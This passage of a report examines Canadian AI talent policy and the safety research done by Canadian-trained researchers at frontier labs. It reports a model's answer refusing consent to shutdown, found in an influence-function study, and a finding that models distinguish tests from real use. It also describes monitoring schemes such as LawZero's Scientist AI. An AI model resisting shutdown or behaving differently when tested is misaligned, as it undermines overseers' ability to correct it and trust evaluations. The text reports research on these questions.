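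Chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, the latter almost twice the target of 160 by March 2026. But the target measures training, so a graduate who takes a job in San Francisco counts as much as one who stays in Toronto. Tony Wu, a former student of Jimmy Ba who went to xAI, presumably counted toward it.

ISED could have tested the strategy much better by asking where these graduates were working one year and five years later, but the evaluation has no such figures. The number of graduates could be high whether nearly all of them stayed or most of them left.

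Of the chairs who answered the evaluators' questions about their own choices, 61 per cent had considered a research post abroad: 40 per cent had looked only at foreign institutions, and 21 per cent at both foreign and Canadian ones. ISED treats this as support for the programme because these researchers had considered going elsewhere and chose Canada.

This has some merit, but the survey went only to people who had taken a chair. It left out researchers who turned one down for a job at Google or Stanford, and those who were never offered one. Considering a post is also very different from having an offer. Only 72 of the 120 chairs replied, so 61 per cent is about 44 people. Depending on how the other 48 would have answered, the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent.

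The interviews have a similar weakness. ISED's evaluators spoke to 38 people, all of whom ran the strategy, advised on it, or belonged to organisations or groups that it funded. They know the programme well but have good reasons to praise it. A more telling finding is that 85 per cent of the chairs who responded valued the freedom to recruit researchers and students, which matches the original reasoning that professors would stay where they could build a group.

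Computing was a weaker part of the offer. Interviewees told the evaluators that access to powerful computers helps attract researchers, but the $40 million project to provide that access ran one to two years late. The organisation in charge spent nothing on it in 2022–23, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about $1.2 million the next year.

### Canada's share of the most elite researchers

The evaluation also found, however, that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10 per cent in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3 per cent in 2022, which put it sixth. ISED took these numbers from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, and defined "most elite" as the top 0.5 per cent.

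The Paulson Institute ranks countries by the researchers whose papers are accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. This is a reasonable way to find active researchers, but the top 0.5 per cent is a small group at one event in one year. A few more or fewer papers from Toronto or Montréal could change Canada's share by several percentage points. The method also misses researchers at companies that have stopped publishing their best results.

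According to ISED, Canada's share fell because other countries added AI researchers faster, even though Canada kept adding them too. That may be true of researchers in general, but it is less plausible for the elite group, which would have had to more than triple in three years for Canada's share to fall this far without its own number falling. So Canada probably had fewer people in the top group in 2022 than three years earlier, if the two rankings are comparable. Some may have moved abroad, and others may have stayed but not had a top-ranked paper that year. The figures don't distinguish between these cases, and they end before the xAI departures of 2023.

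### The fight over new money for the chairs

In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes warned the federal government in a letter of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent" and said they could not recruit with the chairs programme after 31 March 2026. The Canadian Press obtained the letter through an access-to-information request, and paNOW published its report as *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026). The programme then had 126 chairs at 17 universities. The institutes argued that researchers were already deciding where to work in 2026–27 because universities hire nine to twelve months ahead.

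In their letter, the institutes asked for $186 million over ten years for the chairs, as part of a $434 million package that would also support start-ups. They named xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as places that had hired chairholders away in earlier years. Two of the three are universities, so raising the value of the chairs to match industry pay could not have solved the problem. The institutes had reason to stress the danger because they were seeking funding, but they did not give the total number of chairholders who had left.

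The fall 2025 budget did not include the money. The minister's office said it would consider the programme as part of the new national strategy, so the institutes spent the hiring season without an answer.

Prime Minister Mark Carney presented a new federal AI strategy, "AI for All", in 2026. The government promised to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200 and to give the institutes $130 million for commercial programmes, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. It also promised faster entry and an easier path to permanent residence for skilled AI workers.

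University Affairs gives no budget for the chairs, so it is unclear whether the institutes got what they asked for. Duvenaud's award of $150,000 a year allows a rough estimate. At that rate, the institutes' request, which averaged $18.6 million a year, would pay for 124 chairs, about as many as there were when they wrote. Two hundred chairs would cost $30 million a year. The government has therefore either promised more money than the institutes requested, or it will rely partly on existing funds or make the awards smaller. Smaller awards would pay for more chairs, but foreign employers could outbid each one more easily.

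### A loss or an export

The institutes see departures as a loss. They told the government that Canadian inventions "and the talent behind it, frequently leave the country", partly because researchers who want to start a company find too little early support. Business groups made the same case more bluntly in August 2026, when figures from Antoine Nivard's list of Canadian founders in the United States circulated. Lucy Hargreaves, who heads the advocacy group Build Canada, called the figures a "five-alarm fire for policymakers".

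Nivard, who sees successful founders abroad as an export, disagrees with that use of his list. He told McLauchlan that policy shouldn't focus on stopping the drain. He would rather it help founders who want to stay in Canada or move there.

His argument about founders applies only partly to researchers. A founder abroad may invest in Canadian companies or open an office at home, but a researcher employed by a lab doesn't control where the lab spends its money, and the employer owns the results of the work. Canada benefits from the education it paid for only if the researcher publishes, hires former classmates, works with a Canadian professor or comes back.

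Edmonton offers some evidence for both sides. The Alberta graduates who joined DeepMind before 2017 looked like a loss, but they helped persuade the company to open its first foreign office in Edmonton, and two start-ups later came out of that office. These benefits took years, however, and depended on Sutton and his colleagues still being there when DeepMind came. A policy of exporting researchers that let the professors leave too would have given DeepMind much less reason to open an office in Alberta.

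## What the moves meant for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Universities can do much of this work, but answering some questions requires access to a very large model, its training data and enough computing power to study them, as Roger Grosse's group had at Anthropic. Changing how such a model behaves also requires retraining it, which labs seldom let outsiders do.

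Three lab projects from 2022 and 2023 show what people from Canadian institutions did with that access. The models involved are now several generations old.

### Learning from human feedback

At OpenAI, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led a team that started from GPT-3, which was then the company's main language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web text, which is different from doing what a user asks.

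*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team corrected this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked different answers to the same request, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicted which answer a person would prefer. GPT-3 then answered new requests, and the team used reinforcement learning to adjust it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

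The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it usually obeyed harmful instructions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the "human preferences" were a rough average of one small group's views.

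OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later in 2022, and it became a standard part of training AI assistants. Labs have since added other methods, such as replacing some of the human rankings with feedback from AI models.

### Tracing answers to training data

With influence functions, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil hoped to find out whether Anthropic's models were repeating passages they had seen or combining what they had learned. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of an example z on a measured behaviour f as:

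−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is its error on the example. The two gradients, marked ∇, show how the behaviour and the error change when each parameter changes slightly. H is a table of how the parameters interact in their effect on the error. The formula requires the inverse of this table, but the project's largest model had 52 billion parameters, so its full table would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. The team instead treated each layer of the model separately and approximated its part of the table with much smaller tables.

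In one test, the team looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. The smaller model's results mostly just shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", as in the group's arithmetic test about selling clips. For the largest model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing came from imitating similar scenes rather than from sophisticated planning.

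That is useful evidence about an alarming answer, but the method had limits. The team analysed models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and could search only part of the training text. Influence functions also poorly predict what would happen if the model were retrained without a given example.

In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to study reasoning in two models from the Toronto company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. A Canadian lab with its own models can therefore support this kind of research, but Canada has very few such labs.

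### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

Human feedback works only if people can judge the answers. If an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may not be able to tell whether the code is safe. Sutskever and his OpenAI colleagues studied this problem in 2023 by replacing the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a large one.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. To find out how well the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. They mainly measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the copy's score the large model recovered. If the small model scored 60 per cent, the copy scored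 80 and the large model scored 70 after training on the flawed labels, it had recovered half the gap.

In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80 per cent when the team also rewarded it for confident answers, even where it disagreed with its supervisor. The paper presented this as drawing out most of GPT-4's capabilities.

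That summary was too favourable, because the results were much worse for reward modelling, the task of predicting which answer people would prefer. Training from human feedback depends on this task. Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes might be easier for a large model to copy than a small model's mistakes, because the large model was trained on so much human writing.

Researchers outside OpenAI could work on the problem because the experiment works with any pair of models and OpenAI released its code. One follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves mathematically that the stronger model can outperform its supervisor under certain assumptions. It also shows that too much training on the weak labels makes the stronger model learn the supervisor's errors. Of the three projects, the weak-to-strong work is the weakest evidence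 that a safety researcher had to leave university.

### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

The weak-to-strong experiments came from Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Leike that OpenAI announced in July 2023. Its job was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but dissolved the team less than a year later.

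*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that amount. Executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

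Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for computing power. The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In 2024, OpenAI said it had promised the computing power to safety work across the company, not to one team, and was keeping that promise. Even if that is true, the team set up to do the work got much less than its members expected.

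As a board member, Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources thought the team's shortage got worse after this, though one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. By that August, at least five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left the company, based on the departures Fortune (2024) listed.

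Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to work on safety and capability together, without the pressure of frequent product releases. It had published no research by late August 2026, and its website had long offered little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its thinking comes from Sutskever's interviews. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that current models generalise much worse than people do.

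SSI has raised US$7 billion, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to Nvidia's newest computers, which the two companies expected to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Investors were hinting at a first model by August. Sutskever now has the kind of resources that Superalignment lacked, but without published research nobody outside SSI can judge what the company has done for safety with them.

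### The work in Canada

Yoshua Bengio stayed in Montréal rather than joining a frontier lab. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit based there, with about US$30 million from philanthropic donors. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to check other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough. This approach avoids some of the danger of a system with goals, but LawZero still has to show that Scientist AI can be accurate enough. Companies may also prefer agents that act with fewer checks.

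Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments agreed to it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The second edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how they will behave in use. The report is only partly a Canadian achievement, since the British government hosts its secretariat.

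Since leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has contributed mostly through public argument. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. This is a personal judgement, but it carries weight because he helped invent the technology and no longer works for a company that sells it. He has also called on labs to devote about a third of their computing power to safety, well above the share OpenAI promised in 2023.

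In January 2025, three months after leaving Anthropic, David Duvenaud and several co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies now serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who could find it harder to change course through markets or elections. Much depends on whether legal rights and votes would keep their force once institutions no longer needed people's labour. Duvenaud and his co-authors doubt they would, but a more optimistic reader could answer that voters would still control the law and could use AI to defend their interests. The research required no access to a frontier model, although Duvenaud's time at Anthropic may have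 informed it.

The federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. CIFAR runs a research programme for the institute on risks that include malicious use and unintended harm, and awarded the first grants in June 2025. That November, CIFAR started research networks on AI-generated evidence in court and on unequal treatment of different languages. In early 2026 it committed $1 million to an international AI safety initiative and awarded just over $1 million for research on the social and technical sides of safety, as listed in CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*.

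In its 2026 national strategy, the federal government promised $50 million to expand the institute so that it can track new risks, do more technical research and publish evaluations of AI models, according to ISED. Even if all of this is new money, the two federal sums together equal only about 1 per cent of what SSI has raised. The institute would also need the labs' cooperation to evaluate their newest models before release.

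### Did the moves make AI safer?

People who defend the moves argue that safety researchers can do most good where companies build the models. InstructGPT supports their argument, since it changed a product that people were already using. But a job at a lab doesn't guarantee influence, especially when safety work competes with products for resources. Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI, and the Superalignment team he led still went short of chips. InstructGPT was easier for OpenAI to support because it helped the business and needed little computing power. The final training of its largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

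Critics can use InstructGPT to argue that the same moves sped up AI development. For OpenAI's customers, human feedback improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did, and ChatGPT's success then drew more money into the AI race. The usual reply is that somebody else would have done the work, an excuse Hinton has said he consoles himself with. This is plausible for most graduates but less convincing for Hinton and Sutskever, whose skills were rare enough that companies bid against each other for their firm. The criticism barely applies to influence functions, which help people understand a model but do not obviously make it more capable.

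A different worry is that the labs hired away people who could have criticised them independently. Hinton felt he had to leave Google before he could speak freely. Kahn reported that, until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but people who feared losing their shares still had a reason to keep quiet.

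Some of the best-informed critics came from the labs. Leike's complaints about computing power mattered because he had led the team. Duvenaud returned to full-time university work, and Bengio built a research group without joining a lab. The loss is probably greatest when a researcher neither returns to a university nor publishes.

### A missing count

These arguments rest on a few well-known people, and a count of safety researchers by place of training would be better evidence. It would show how many people who trained in Toronto, Montréal and Edmonton do safety research at the labs, how many do it in Canada, and how many went to the labs to do other work. If it included dates, it could also separate those who left before 2017 from those who trained under the strategy.

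Nobody seems to have published a count of the researchers who moved from Canada's AI institutes into safety work at the frontier labs. Element AI's 2019 figures cover AI researchers in general, and the federal evaluation does not follow graduates into their jobs. Someone could start by matching the names on the labs' safety papers with doctoral records, but this would miss people at companies such as SSI that publish nothing. They would also have to decide whether to count work such as Lowe's on InstructGPT, which made a model both better behaved and easier to sell.
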